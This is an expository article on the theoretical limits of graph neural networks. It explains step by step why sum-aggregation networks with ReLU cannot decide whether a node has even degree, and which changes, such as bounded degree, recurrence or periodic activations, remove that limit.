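# Parity and Other Counting Queries That Graph Neural Networks Cannot Express, and What Such Limits Say About Model Capabilities

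## Graph neural networks and what it means to express a query

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. Molecules can be represented as graphs, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and so can road networks and records of who paid whom. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (Schönherr and Lutz, 2025) lists drug discovery, fraud detection, shopping recommendations and traffic forecasting among the applications of GNNs. A GNN stores a vector (a list of numbers) at each node and updates it several times, each time using the node's current vector and those of its neighbours. The final vectors give the output, such as a yes or no for each node.

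Theorists have studied which outputs such a network can produce at all. Some of their results are surprising because the impossible tasks are easy for a person or a few lines of ordinary code. No GNN of one much-studied kind can decide, for nodes of every degree, whether a node has an even or an odd number of neighbours. This property, called parity, has been a test case in the theory of neural networks since the single-layer perceptrons of the 1960s, and it is one again for the transformers behind today's language models. To state such results exactly and judge what they imply about a trained model, we need precise definitions of the network, the question and a right answer.

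### Graphs and layers

The graphs in this theory are finite and undirected, with no self-loops and at most one edge between any two nodes. The neighbours of a node v, written N(v), are the nodes that share an edge with it, and its degree is the number of neighbours it has. Nodes may have labels, such as the type of an atom, which each node's starting vector encodes as zeros and ones. Without labels, every node starts with the same value, such as 1.

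A GNN is a stack of layers. Each layer replaces the vector x(v) at every node v by a new vector x′(v):

x′(v) = comb( x(v), agg{ x(u) : u in N(v) } )

The aggregation function, agg, merges the neighbours' vectors into one. The braces stand for a multiset, a collection in which order does not matter but repetition does, so a vector shared by two neighbours counts twice. The combination function, comb, turns the node's own vector and the aggregate into the new vector. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) showed in *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?* that many designs then in use fit this pattern. Weights may differ between layers, but each layer applies the same two functions at every node. One network can therefore run on graphs of any size, and renaming the nodes cannot change the result.

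In the version at issue here, agg is the sum and comb is a small feedforward network, which alternates weighted sums with a fixed nonlinear function. The usual nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones by zero. Barceló, Geerts and colleagues (2025), in *A Logical View of GNN-Style Computation and the Role of Activation Functions*, write a layer of the simplest sort with weight matrices, which for ReLU gives

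x′(v) = ReLU( W₁ · x(v) + W₂ · (sum of x(u) over all u in N(v)) + b )

Here W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants (the bias), and ReLU acts on each entry separately. Training sets W₁, W₂ and b. Many designs put several such steps inside one combination function. According to *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Grohe, 2021), this adds nothing to what GNNs can compute in principle, since a few simple layers can compute the same function as one complicated layer.

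For example, a graph with nodes a, b, c and d and edges a–b, a–c, b–c and c–d is a triangle with a tail. If every node's vector is a single number, starting at 1, and W₁ = −2, W₂ = 1 and the bias b = 0, then a node's new value is the sum of its neighbours' values minus twice its own, or zero if that is negative. Nodes a and b each have two neighbours, so they get ReLU(2 − 2) = 0. Node c has three and gets ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. Node d has one and gets ReLU(1 − 2) = 0. A second layer with the same weights would take these new values as input.

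| Node | Degree | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 0 | ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 0 | ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 |
| c | 3 | 1 | 1 | ReLU(0 − 2) = 0 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 0 | ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 |

An acceptance rule turns the final number into a yes or a no. In *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*, Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026) count a value above zero as yes and any other value as no. By this rule, the two-layer network gives yes at a, b and d, and no at c. Other authors require a margin between the two answers. Grohe, for example, requires yes-values to be at least 1 − ε and no-values to be at most ε, for some fixed ε below one half.

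### Sum, mean and maximum

Besides the sum, the common aggregations are the mean and the maximum, taken entry by entry. If a node's neighbours hold the values 1, 1 and 4, the sum is 6, the mean is 2 and the maximum is 4. If each value occurs twice as often, giving 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, the sum rises to 12, while the mean and the maximum stay the same. According to Xu and colleagues, the mean preserves the proportions in which values occur, the maximum preserves only which values occur, and the sum can preserve the whole multiset. The sum doesn't always do so, since the neighbourhoods 1, 1, 4 and 2, 4 both add up to 6. A network that has to tell them apart must recode the values before adding them. Xu and colleagues proved that a suitable recoding exists if the number of neighbours is capped.

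The weakness of mean and maximum aggregation is clearest on a star graph, which has a centre node joined to k leaves and no other edges. If every node starts at 1, the leaves have equal values after every layer, because each has the centre as its only neighbour. The mean and maximum of k equal numbers are both that number, so the centre ends with the same value whether it has one leaf or a million. In 2023, Rosenbluth, Toenshoff and Grohe used star graphs in *Some Might Say All You Need Is Sum* to prove that GNNs with only mean or only maximum aggregation cannot count neighbours. Practitioners still use the mean. Schönherr and Lutz give the example of Pinterest's recommender system PinSAGE, and remark that the mean suits random sampling when a node has a great many neighbours.

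### How far information travels

In one layer, a node's new vector depends on its own old vector and those of its direct neighbours. After two layers it also depends on the neighbours' neighbours. After L layers it depends only on nodes at most L steps away, a property called locality.

In the four-node graph, nodes a and b lie two steps from d, so their starting values can affect d from the second layer on. The edge between a and b can affect d only from the third layer on, because deleting it changes the vectors of a and b in the first layer at the earliest, that of c in the second, and that of d in the third. A two-layer network, whatever its weights, therefore gives d the same value with or without the edge.

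Some questions need information from arbitrarily far away. Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of a classifier that should answer yes at every node if the graph contains an isolated node, one with no neighbours, and no at every node otherwise. Extra layers do not help, because no path leads from the isolated node to the others. The standard remedy is a global readout, an additional input to the combination function that aggregates over the whole graph:

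x′(v) = comb( x(v), sum of x(u) over u in N(v), sum of x(u) over all nodes u )

If layers can also sum values over the whole graph, a graph neural network can determine whether a graph has an isolated node in two layers. The first computes ReLU(1 − degree) at each node, which is 1 if the node is isolated and 0 otherwise. The second gives every node the sum of these values over the graph. This sum is the number of isolated nodes, so it is positive exactly when the graph has at least one. Grohe mentions a nearly equivalent alternative to the global sum, a virtual node with an edge to every other node.

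### Node queries and a worked threshold

A node query is a yes-or-no question about a node in a graph whose answer does not depend on how the nodes are named. Soeteman and colleagues treat it formally as the collection of all pairs of a graph and one of its nodes for which the answer is yes. This collection must respect isomorphism, which means that if a renaming turns one graph into another and carries the chosen node along, either both pairs belong to the collection or neither does. "Does v have at least three neighbours?" is a node query, but "is v node number 7?" is not, because its answer depends on the naming. The even-degree query asks whether v has an even number of neighbours. In the four-node graph, the answer is yes at a and b and no at c and d. The answer is also yes at any isolated node, since zero is even.

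A GNN expresses a query if, for some fixed setting of its weights, it gives the right answer at every node of every allowed graph. A network that is wrong at even one node of one enormous graph does not express the query. Soeteman and colleagues prove that sum networks with ReLU cannot express the even-degree query. These networks can express "at least three neighbours".

The construction for that threshold needs one layer. Every node starts at 1, so the sum over the neighbours is the degree d. The combination function passes d to two ReLU units, one with bias −2 and the other with bias −3, and subtracts the second result from the first:

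ReLU(d − 2) − ReLU(d − 3)

| Degree d | ReLU(d − 2) | ReLU(d − 3) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 98 | 97 | 1 |

Both units give zero up to degree 2. From degree 3 on, they grow at the same rate, and their difference stays at 1. The formula is a case of an identity in *The Boolean Power of ReLU* (Barceló, Lanzinger and colleagues, 2026): ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) equals z clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Here z is d − 2. For any other threshold p, the formula is ReLU(d − p + 1) − ReLU(d − p).

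ReLU(d − 2) alone is enough for a yes-or-no answer, since it is positive exactly when d is at least 3. The second unit matters when further layers use the output. Suppose the query is whether v has at least two neighbours that themselves have at least three neighbours. With outputs of exactly 0 and 1, the next layer's sum is the number of such neighbours, and another threshold gives the answer. Without the second unit, a single neighbour of degree 4 would contribute 2 to the sum, the same as two neighbours of degree 3. Grohe's account of how GNNs evaluate logical formulas relies on this method, with each layer adding a 0-or-1 entry for one more part of the formula and later layers counting those entries.

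### One network for all sizes, or one for each size

"Every allowed graph" can mean two things. Uniform expressivity requires a single network, with fixed weights, that is correct on graphs of all sizes. Size-bounded expressivity, which most papers call non-uniform, requires only that for each maximum size n, some network is correct on graphs up to that size. The network for n = 1,000 may have different weights and many more units than the one for n = 100. The threshold network above is uniform because its two units work for a node with any number of neighbours.

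According to *Future Directions in the Theory of Graph Machine Learning* (2024), most results on what GNNs can express are size-bounded. Rosenbluth and colleagues find this unsatisfactory in both practice and theory. A GNN with a size-bounded guarantee may still fail on graphs larger than those well represented in its training data, so users might have to train on very large graphs and retrain whenever the graphs grow. Some of these proofs also use networks exponentially large in n.

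The gap between the standards can nevertheless be small. In *Is Uniform Expressivity Too Restrictive?*, Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto (2024) replaced ReLU with the sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and studied queries that combine thresholds on neighbours with "and" and "not". For some of these queries, no single sigmoid network is correct on all graphs. But if the network can grow with the largest degree Δ in the graph, it only needs to grow in proportion to log log Δ. With base-2 logarithms, log log Δ is about 5 when Δ is a billion. So even when a query is impossible to express in the uniform sense, modest networks can still handle every graph likely to arise in practice. Whether they do depends on the query and the activation function.

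### Expressing a query and learning it

Grohe distinguishes between an architecture (a fixed layout with open weights), a network with its weights filled in, and the function that the network computes. Expressivity concerns whether any choice of weights makes the architecture compute the right function. Learning concerns whether a training procedure, given labelled examples, finds such weights. Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto say that the question of expressivity "precedes any learning aspect". Training cannot fully learn a query that no weights express, and it may fail to learn a query even when suitable weights exist.

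Proofs of learnability need their own assumptions. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca et al., 2026) proves that certain GNNs learn some algorithms without error, with high probability, if node degrees are bounded and numbers have finite precision. The method trains small feedforward networks on the instructions that a single node carries out, then uses them as the GNN's combination function. It covers algorithms including breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford for shortest paths. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) addresses the separate question of performance on graphs larger than those used in training.

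In existing experiments, what a GNN can express tends to match what it learns, though only loosely. Barceló and colleagues (2020) trained GNNs on synthetic graphs labelled by logical formulas. Those without a global readout struggled to fit even the training data, while those with one generalised to graphs of sizes absent from training. Rosenbluth and colleagues, also using synthetic data, found that the functions they had proved expressible were learnable to some extent.

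Suppose a trained sum network with ReLU gives wrong answers about which nodes have at least three neighbours. The two-unit construction shows that suitable weights exist, so the fault lies in the data or the training run, and more examples or a fresh start may fix it. If the same network gets even degree wrong, no further training will remove every error on graphs of all sizes, and removing them requires changing the architecture or restricting the inputs. The theorem does not determine how many errors a given network makes or at which degrees, and a network may still be right on every graph its users supply. The errors alone do not show whether the network can express the query. One working set of weights is enough to prove that it can, but proving that it cannot requires an argument about all possible weights.

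Writers often conflate four different reasons why a network gives wrong answers. The first is invariance, where the architecture gives equal outputs on two different inputs whatever its weights. For GNNs, a procedure called colour refinement identifies such inputs. The second is locality, where the answer at a node depends on something more than L steps away and the network has only L layers. Third, the node may receive all the relevant information, but no function that the units can compute turns it into the right answer. Fourth, sometimes the right weights exist but training does not find them.

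## Even degree: why sum networks with ReLU fail

If every node starts at 1, one layer of summing gives each node its own degree. To answer the even-degree query, the network then only has to compute whether that number is even. Soeteman and colleagues prove that no sum–ReLU network can do this for all degrees. They also prove that the obstacle is ReLU arithmetic rather than missing information, since a sum network that can use any continuous combination function needs just one layer. Some continuous functions equal 1 at every even number and 0 at every odd one.

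In a single-layer network, the ReLU feedforward network takes the degree d as its only input and computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces. The threshold function from the previous section, for example, bends at 2 and at 3. After its last bend, any such function is a single straight line, which changes sign at most once. From some degree on, the network's output is therefore always yes or always no, while the correct answer keeps alternating.

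Additional layers make the proof harder, because a node then sums values that already depend on degrees. Rosenbluth (2025), in *On The Uniform Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks*, notes that ReLU feedforward networks cannot approximate x² over all real numbers. Yet a GNN with three layers can compute the square of a degree exactly on some graphs, as an example below shows. A proof for any number of layers must therefore cover every function of the degree that a network can compute by summing over several layers.

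### Two values on a star

Soeteman and colleagues use star graphs with k leaves. The centre has degree k, so the correct answer there is yes for k = 2, 4, 6 and so on, and no for k = 1, 3, 5 and so on. All nodes start with the same value, so the k leaves stay equal to one another after every layer, whatever the weights. That leaves only two vectors to follow, one for the centre and one for the leaves:

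new centre = comb( centre, k · leaf )

new leaf = comb( leaf, centre )

The number k enters the computation only through the product in the first line.

In the simplest example, each layer replaces a node's value with the sum of its neighbours' values. ReLU has no effect because all the values are positive.

| | Centre | Each leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | k | 1 |
| After layer 2 | k | k |
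| After layer 3 | k² | k |

In the second layer, the leaves receive the value k from the centre. In the third, the centre sums these k values to get k². Each new power of k takes two layers, one to send the previous power to the leaves and one to sum it at the centre. After L layers, the highest exponent of k at the centre is at most L/2, rounded up.

### Every value is eventually a polynomial

A function of k is eventually polynomial if it equals some polynomial in k for all k beyond some threshold. The main step of the proof is to show by induction that, after every layer of any sum–ReLU network, each entry of the centre's vector and of the leaves' vector is eventually polynomial in k. This is true at the start, and every operation inside a layer preserves it.

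At the start every entry is a constant, and a constant counts as a polynomial.

Now suppose the claim holds after some layer. In the next layer, the centre's aggregate is k times the leaves' vector, and k times a polynomial is a polynomial. A leaf's aggregate is a copy of the centre's vector, so it is eventually polynomial too.

Each unit of the combination function forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias and applies ReLU. Once k is past the thresholds of all the inputs, the value before ReLU is a polynomial h(k). If h is constant, ReLU gives a constant. Otherwise h has only finitely many roots, so for large enough k it is either always positive, and ReLU returns h, or always negative, and ReLU returns zero. In every case, the unit's output is eventually polynomial.

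For instance, the third layer of the example could instead have the weights W₁ = 10 and W₂ = −1. After layer 2, the centre holds k and the leaves' values sum to k², so the centre now gets ReLU(10k − k²). This is 9 at k = 1, rises to 25 at k = 5 and falls back to 9 at k = 9. The polynomial 10k − k² has roots at 0 and 10 and is negative beyond 10, so the output is zero for every k from 10 on. At a leaf, the same unit gives ReLU(10k − k) = 9k, which is positive for every k.

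A network has finitely many units, so there is a largest threshold. When k is above it, each ReLU either always outputs zero or always passes its input through unchanged, so the network's output at the centre is one fixed polynomial in k.

### From a polynomial to a wrong answer

Soeteman and colleagues end their proof by saying that the even-degree query is not eventually polynomial. This skips a small step. The network's output only has to be positive on even stars and zero or negative on odd ones, not exactly 1 and 0, so outputs of −2, 7, 0, 0.1, −300 and 4 on the first six stars would all be correct. The proof still has to rule out a polynomial that is positive at every large even number and zero or negative at every large odd one.

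For large k, the network's output at the centre of a star with k leaves is a polynomial p(k). If p is zero everywhere, the network answers no on every large star. Otherwise, p has finitely many roots and keeps a single sign beyond the largest one, so the network again gives the same answer on every large star. Since the right answer alternates as k increases, the network is wrong at the centre of every second star from some size on. This holds for every choice of weights, so no sum–ReLU network expresses the even-degree query.

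For example, a small network with W₁ = 4, W₂ = −1 and a bias of −3 in its third layer gives the centre the value ReLU(4k − k² − 3).

| Leaves k | 4k − k² − 3 | Output | Network's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | no | yes |
| 5 | −8 | 0 | no | no |
| 6 | −15 | 0 | no | yes |

The polynomial has roots at 1 and 3, which let the network answer correctly for the first three stars. From four leaves on, it always answers no, which is wrong whenever k is even. A network with more layers or units can have more roots and bends, so it can stay correct up to a larger k, but any given network eventually gives a wrong answer.

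Other ways of reading the answer from the network's output do not help. Many classifiers produce one number for yes and another for no, and choose the larger. The difference between the two numbers is eventually polynomial, so its sign also eventually stops changing. Requiring a margin between yes-values and no-values only makes the task harder.

### Changes to the network that do not help

Soeteman and colleagues allow only rational weights, but the proof works for real weights too, because polynomials with real coefficients also have finitely many roots. It holds for any fixed number of layers and any fixed number of units per layer.

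The same argument works for any activation function made of finitely many polynomial pieces, such as the leaky ReLU (which has a small slope for negative inputs instead of none), the squared ReLU, and the step function that jumps from 0 to 1. For large enough k, the input to such a unit is a polynomial in k. Unless that polynomial is constant, it tends to positive or negative infinity as k grows, so it eventually stays in the outermost piece on that side. The unit's output is then a polynomial applied to a polynomial, which is again a polynomial, so the induction still works.

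Adding explicit branching does not let these networks detect even degree either. Soeteman and colleagues also study semilinear combination functions, which consist of weighted sums and steps of the form "if x is positive, output y, otherwise output z". Once a star is large enough, the sign of x no longer changes as leaves are added, so each step always takes the same branch.

Using mean or maximum aggregation alongside the sum does not help either, because on a star both pass the leaves' polynomial to the centre unchanged. A global readout adds centre + k · leaf, which is also a polynomial. Rosenbluth proves that sum networks become strictly more expressive if each message may depend on the receiving node as well as the sender. But the centre of a star still receives k equal messages, and if a ReLU network computes them, they are eventually polynomial. These stronger networks therefore also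 fail on even degree.

Stars are convenient for the proof, but other graphs would do. In a complete graph, every node is a neighbour of every other. With k + 1 nodes, each node has degree k and all nodes hold the same value after every layer, so the update is simply

new value = comb( value, k · value )

and the same induction shows that the network's answer settles.

### Where the proof needs its assumptions

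The number of layers has to be fixed. If it could grow with the graph, there might be no largest threshold. One simple way to find the parity of d is to subtract 2 until 0 or 1 is left, which takes about d/2 steps. Recurrent GNNs can carry out such procedures because the number of times they repeat their layers depends on the input graph. Rosenbluth proves that recurrent sum networks can compute every computable function that gives equal values to nodes that colour refinement cannot tell apart. Such nodes always have equal degrees, so even degree is one of these functions. Rosenbluth accordingly notes that one effect of fixing the number of layers is that repetition cannot make up for weak functions inside them.

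The proof also needs the leaves to be alike. Suppose instead that the leaves carry the numbers 1 to k as an extra input. In the first layer the centre counts its leaves and gets k. In the second, leaf number i receives k and computes ReLU(k − 2i). In the third, the centre adds up the results. For k = 4 the total is 2 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 2, and for k = 5 it is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4. In general,

total = k²/4 − k/2 if k is even

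total = k²/4 − k/2 + 1/4 if k is odd

The centre can obtain both k and k², so it can compute k²/4 − k/2 separately and subtract it from the total. The remainder is 0 for an even degree and 1/4 for an odd one. It depends on parity because the leaves now switch on or off at different points, and the number of leaves that satisfy 2i ≤ k is k/2 rounded down.

This method depends on which numbers the leaves carry. If three leaves carry 2, 3 and 4, the total is 0 and the remainder is −3/4, which is neither of the two expected values. Soeteman and colleagues study networks that receive an identifier at each node but must give the same answer whichever identifiers the nodes have. They prove that if such a network must also output at least 1 for yes and at most 0 for no, replacing every identifier with 0 leaves all its answers unchanged. The leaves are then alike again, so the network still cannot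 express even degree. If any positive output counts as yes, it is an open question whether identifiers let sum–ReLU networks express anything new.

### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid and tanh are not piecewise polynomial. The output of a sigmoid unit with input k approaches 1 as k grows but never reaches it, which no polynomial does. The claim that every value is eventually polynomial is therefore false for networks that use these functions.

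*The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks* (Grohe, 2024) concludes that sum networks with ReLU cannot express even degree. The article proves that, for every query in a certain logic with counting, there is a family of networks that computes it, with one network for each graph size. It then remarks that a single network for all sizes is not always enough, and gives even degree as the counterexample. Grohe's proof sketch uses stars, where the network's value at the centre is "approximately piecewise polynomial" in the number of leaves. To express even degree, that value would have to alternate between 1 and 0 as leaves are added, and such a function is far from any polynomial. The remark covers all activation functions that piecewise linear functions approximate well in a precise sense, including the sigmoid, tanh and softplus, which is ln(1 + e^z).

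Approximation alone does not prove that these networks fail if any positive output means yes, because a network could in principle alternate between tiny positive and tiny negative values, all extremely close to the polynomial 0. Large stars are also a difficulty. Grohe bounds the error from replacing a smooth activation function with straight pieces, but the bound grows with a power of the number of nodes, so it does not guarantee that one replacement is accurate on stars of every size.

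O-minimality, a concept from mathematical logic, supplies an exact argument. Consider a system made up of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and perhaps other functions. The system is o-minimal if every set of real numbers that can be defined in it using inequalities, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists" consists of finitely many points and intervals. Adding the sine function breaks this condition, because sin(x) is positive on infinitely many separate intervals. In the 1990s the logician Alex Wilkie proved that adding the exponential function to the real numbers with addition and multiplication keeps the system o-minimal.

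This theorem applies to stars because the two update rules still make sense when a real number x replaces k, the number of leaves. With sigmoid or tanh units, the centre's output is then a function of x defined using arithmetic and the exponential function. By Wilkie's theorem, the set of x where this output is positive consists of finitely many points and intervals. Beyond the last endpoint, the output is either always positive or never positive. The network therefore gives the same answer for every large enough whole number k, as it does with ReLU, so no network with sigmoid or tanh units expresses the even-degree query, even if any positive output counts as yes.

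The same argument applies to softplus and to networks that mix all these functions, but not to a cosine unit, since cos(πk) is 1 for every even k and −1 for every odd k.

### The origin of the polynomial method

The polynomial argument comes from a 2023 paper by Rosenbluth and colleagues, which compares aggregation functions. One of its test cases is a star whose k leaves all hold the same number c, which the centre should output. Mean aggregation computes this directly. For a sum network, the paper shows that the output, as a function of k and c, always agrees with one of finitely many polynomials in which every term containing c also contains k.

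Rosenbluth's dissertation shows how each operation changes a finite list of candidate polynomials. Applying ReLU adds at most the zero polynomial. Weighted sums combine candidates into new ones, but the list stays finite. Summing over the leaves multiplies a candidate by k. Soeteman and colleagues use the same observations for even degree, but with a threshold instead of a finite list.

The 2023 paper also contains a general theorem about stars on which every node starts at 1. If networks of the kind the paper studies can approximate a function to any accuracy, the function's value at the centre must converge to a polynomial in k. The theorem allows real weights and any combination of sum, mean and maximum aggregation. The function that is 1 for even k and 0 for odd k does not converge to a polynomial, because a polynomial that stayed close to it would have to be bounded and therefore constant,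 and every constant is at least 1/2 away from 0 or from 1.

The 2023 theorem therefore already ruled out computing parity as a number. Soeteman and colleagues prove directly that these networks cannot express the yes-or-no query either. They note that this result does not follow from the known zero-one laws for GNNs, which concern large random graphs.

Rosenbluth and colleagues' method also limits how late the first error can come. Although the threshold beyond which a network's answer settles depends on its weights, this limit depends only on its architecture. They prove that for a given architecture, the centre's output is a piecewise polynomial in k with at most q pieces, each of degree at most r, whatever the weights. Each switch between yes and no within a piece requires a root, so a piece can be right on at most r + 1 consecutive stars. Every network with this architecture must therefore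 make a mistake on some star with at most q(r + 1) + 1 leaves. Training cannot move the first error beyond that point, though a larger architecture may. For numerical outputs, they prove that every network with a given architecture differs from the alternating function on some star by at least a fixed positive amount, which again depends only on the architecture.

### Graphs of bounded degree

The theorem remains true if all inputs are trees, or if all are planar graphs (graphs that can be drawn without crossing edges), because every star is both a tree and planar.

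The theorem does not apply to graphs with a cap on the degree. If no node has more than Δ neighbours, the only stars left are those with at most Δ leaves, and a network whose answers settle only beyond Δ may be right on all of them. In organic molecules, for example, an atom seldom has more than four bonds, so the proof does not rule out a sum–ReLU network that gives the right answer at every atom. In a record of payments, an account may have any number of partners, so the theorem applies unless there is a known limit on that number.

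## Even degree with a size limit or a different activation function

The proof for stars assumes that degrees have no upper limit, that the network has a fixed number of layers, and that its activation function does not keep oscillating as its input grows. If we drop any one of these assumptions, some network can express the even-degree query, and most of these networks are small enough to write out in full.

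### One bend for each degree

Suppose that no node has more than four neighbours. One layer of summing gives each node its degree d, and the combination function can then compute

1 − d + 2·ReLU(d − 1) − 2·ReLU(d − 2) + 2·ReLU(d − 3)

The function falls from 1 to 0 between d = 0 and d = 1. It changes direction at each of d = 1, 2 and 3, where another ReLU term becomes active.

| Degree d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
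|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Network's answer | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Right answer | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The line has no bend after degree 3, so it keeps rising. The network outputs yes at every degree from 4 on, which is wrong for the odd ones.

For a larger maximum degree D, the same pattern works with bends at 1, 2, 3, ..., D − 1. Any continuous function made of straight pieces needs at least that many bends, because it has to fall somewhere between 0 and 1, rise somewhere between 1 and 2, fall again between 2 and 3, and so on, with a bend at each change of direction. In a network with one hidden layer and d as its only input, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend, so the network needs at least D − 1 units, or 999 for degrees up to 1,000.

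### Folding the number line

Depth makes the network much smaller. Two ReLU units compute an absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). For degrees up to 16, the network replaces d with its distance from 8, then replaces that result with its distance from 4, and repeats the step with 2 and then 1.

| Degree d | Distance from 8 | Then from 4 | Then from 2 | Then from 1 | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
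| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | even |
| 13 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | odd |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | even |
| 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | even (wrong) |

Subtracting an even number and dropping any minus sign does not change whether a number is even. Each of the first three steps therefore preserves parity while halving the range, from 0–16 to 0–8, then to 0–4 and 0–2. The last step turns 0 and 2 into 1, and 1 into 0. For inputs above 16, no step produces a negative number, so the four steps subtract 15 in total, the output is positive, and the answer is always yes.

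Each additional fold uses two ReLU units and doubles the range, so a maximum degree of D takes about log₂ D folds. Degrees up to 16 need eight units, and degrees up to 1,048,576 need forty, whereas a single hidden layer would need more than a million for the latter. The folds can all be in one deep combination function or spread over several GNN layers that give the neighbours' values a weight of zero.

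### A family of networks

No degree in a graph with n nodes exceeds n − 1, so the one-layer construction yields a family of networks, one for each n, that together answer the query on all graphs. Grohe determined exactly which node queries such families can answer under two conditions. The depth, counting both the layers of the GNN and the depth of the feedforward networks inside them, must stay below a fixed limit for all n. The weight, which is the number of units plus the absolute values of all parameters, may grow at most polynomially in n. The one-layer networks satisfy both conditions, since their depth never changes and their biases add up to about n²/2. The folding networks have a smaller weight but fail the first condition because their depth grows with log n.

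Grohe's theorem matches these families with a logic, the guarded fragment of first-order logic with counting. Its formulas can refer to whole numbers as well as nodes, and can count nodes and then add, multiply and compare the counts. "Guarded" means that a formula can only move from a node to that node's neighbours. If deg(v) stands for the number of neighbours of v, the logic expresses even degree as

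there is a whole number y, at most deg(v), with 2·y = deg(v)

Weaker logics lack the variable y. Graded modal logic also counts neighbours, combining statements such as "at least three neighbours are red" with "and" and "not". But each number in it is a fixed constant, so a formula can list the even degrees only up to some limit.

According to the theorem, a query has a family of the required kind exactly when the guarded logic can define it using built-in relations, which are fixed tables of numbers that do not depend on the graph. The even-degree query needs no such table. As a corollary, all these queries belong to TC⁰, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of bounded depth and polynomial size whose gates test whether enough of their inputs are 1.

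The logic needs built-in relations because a family's network for n = 101 need not resemble its network for n = 100, and no program has to exist that produces the networks. For any set of whole numbers, even one for which no program can decide membership, some family outputs yes at every node exactly when the graph's size is in the set. Each network only has to output the right constant for its size.

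### A number of rounds that grows with the input

A recurrent GNN, which can repeat its layers as often as the input requires, needs only three ReLU units to subtract 2 again and again. It counts the neighbours once and then keeps applying the rule

new x = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2)

which leaves 0 and 1 as they are and subtracts 2 from every larger whole number. Starting from 7, the values are 5, 3, 1, 1 and so on. Folding takes fewer rounds if each node also receives a power of two p that is at least as large as its degree. In every round the node replaces x by |x − p/2| and p by p/2, and it stops when p is 1. With p = 16 these are the four folds in the table above.

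*Repetition Makes Perfect* (Rosenbluth and Grohe, 2025) gives the details of the general theorem that recurrent sum networks can compute whatever colour refinement allows. A single layer with ReLU units and rational weights is enough if it is repeated until one entry of a node's vector signals that the node has finished. Every node must also receive the number of nodes in the graph as input. An earlier theorem by Grohe covered only graphs up to a given size, and concerned telling graphs apart rather than computing functions.

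Their proof builds on a 1992 result by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag, who showed that a repeated ReLU network can simulate any computer program by storing its memory in the digits of a few numbers. The encoding uses only the digits 1 and 3 in base 4. A node in a graph receives only the sum of its neighbours' numbers, which usually contains other digits and so is not a valid encoding. Rosenbluth and Grohe therefore have the network translate outgoing messages into ordinary binary fractions, which remain valid when added, and translate the sum back. Another part of the network synchronises the nodes, since some need more rounds than others for the same calculation. The overhead is polynomial, but the bound they get from the proof is of the order of n¹⁰k², where k is the length of the longest node label. The theorem shows what repetition makes possible, but for even degree the three-unit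 rule needs far less computation.

### A periodic activation function

A graph neural network with a periodic activation function can test for even degree without a size limit or repeated rounds. For example, cos²(πd/2) is continuous and equals 1 at every even degree d and 0 at every odd one. Grohe's theorem on families does not cover this function, since no function with finitely many straight pieces stays close to a cosine over the whole number line.

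Soeteman and colleagues prove that sum networks with continuous combination functions can express parity and every other node query whose answer depends only on a fixed number of rounds of colour refinement. Their construction numbers the colours, applies the exponential function to these numbers and adds up the results, so that different multisets of colours give different sums. A final continuous function maps the numbers for a yes answer to 1 and those for a no answer to 0.

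The same trick can decide whether a degree is prime. In *Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2024) point out that a network that may use any function of real numbers can recognise any set of degrees in one round, including sets that no program can decide. This is possible because the function already contains the answer for every degree. Such results show what information reaches a node, but not whether anyone could build or train the network. The cosine is a less extreme case because it is easy to compute.

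This approach requires a precise value of π. Suppose a network stores π as 3.14 and counts an output above one half as yes. Its answers are right up to degree 986. At 987 the accumulated error in the angle passes π/4 and the answer is wrong. Near degree 1,972 the outputs are almost completely reversed, close to 0 at 1,972 and close to 1 at 1,973. If π has a relative error of ε, the first mistake comes at a degree of about 1/(2ε), so doubling the range takes one more binary digit of π. The threshold of one half also matters, because if every positive output counted as yes, this network would already be wrong at degree 1, where it computes about 0.0000006 instead of 0.

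Even an exact cosine cannot recover the parity if rounding has already removed it from the sum. A whole number's last binary digit determines whether it is even or odd, and floating-point formats drop the last digits of large numbers. The standard 32-bit format can store every whole number up to 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217, so a node that adds up ones stops at 16,777,216. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, a running sum of ones stops at 256.

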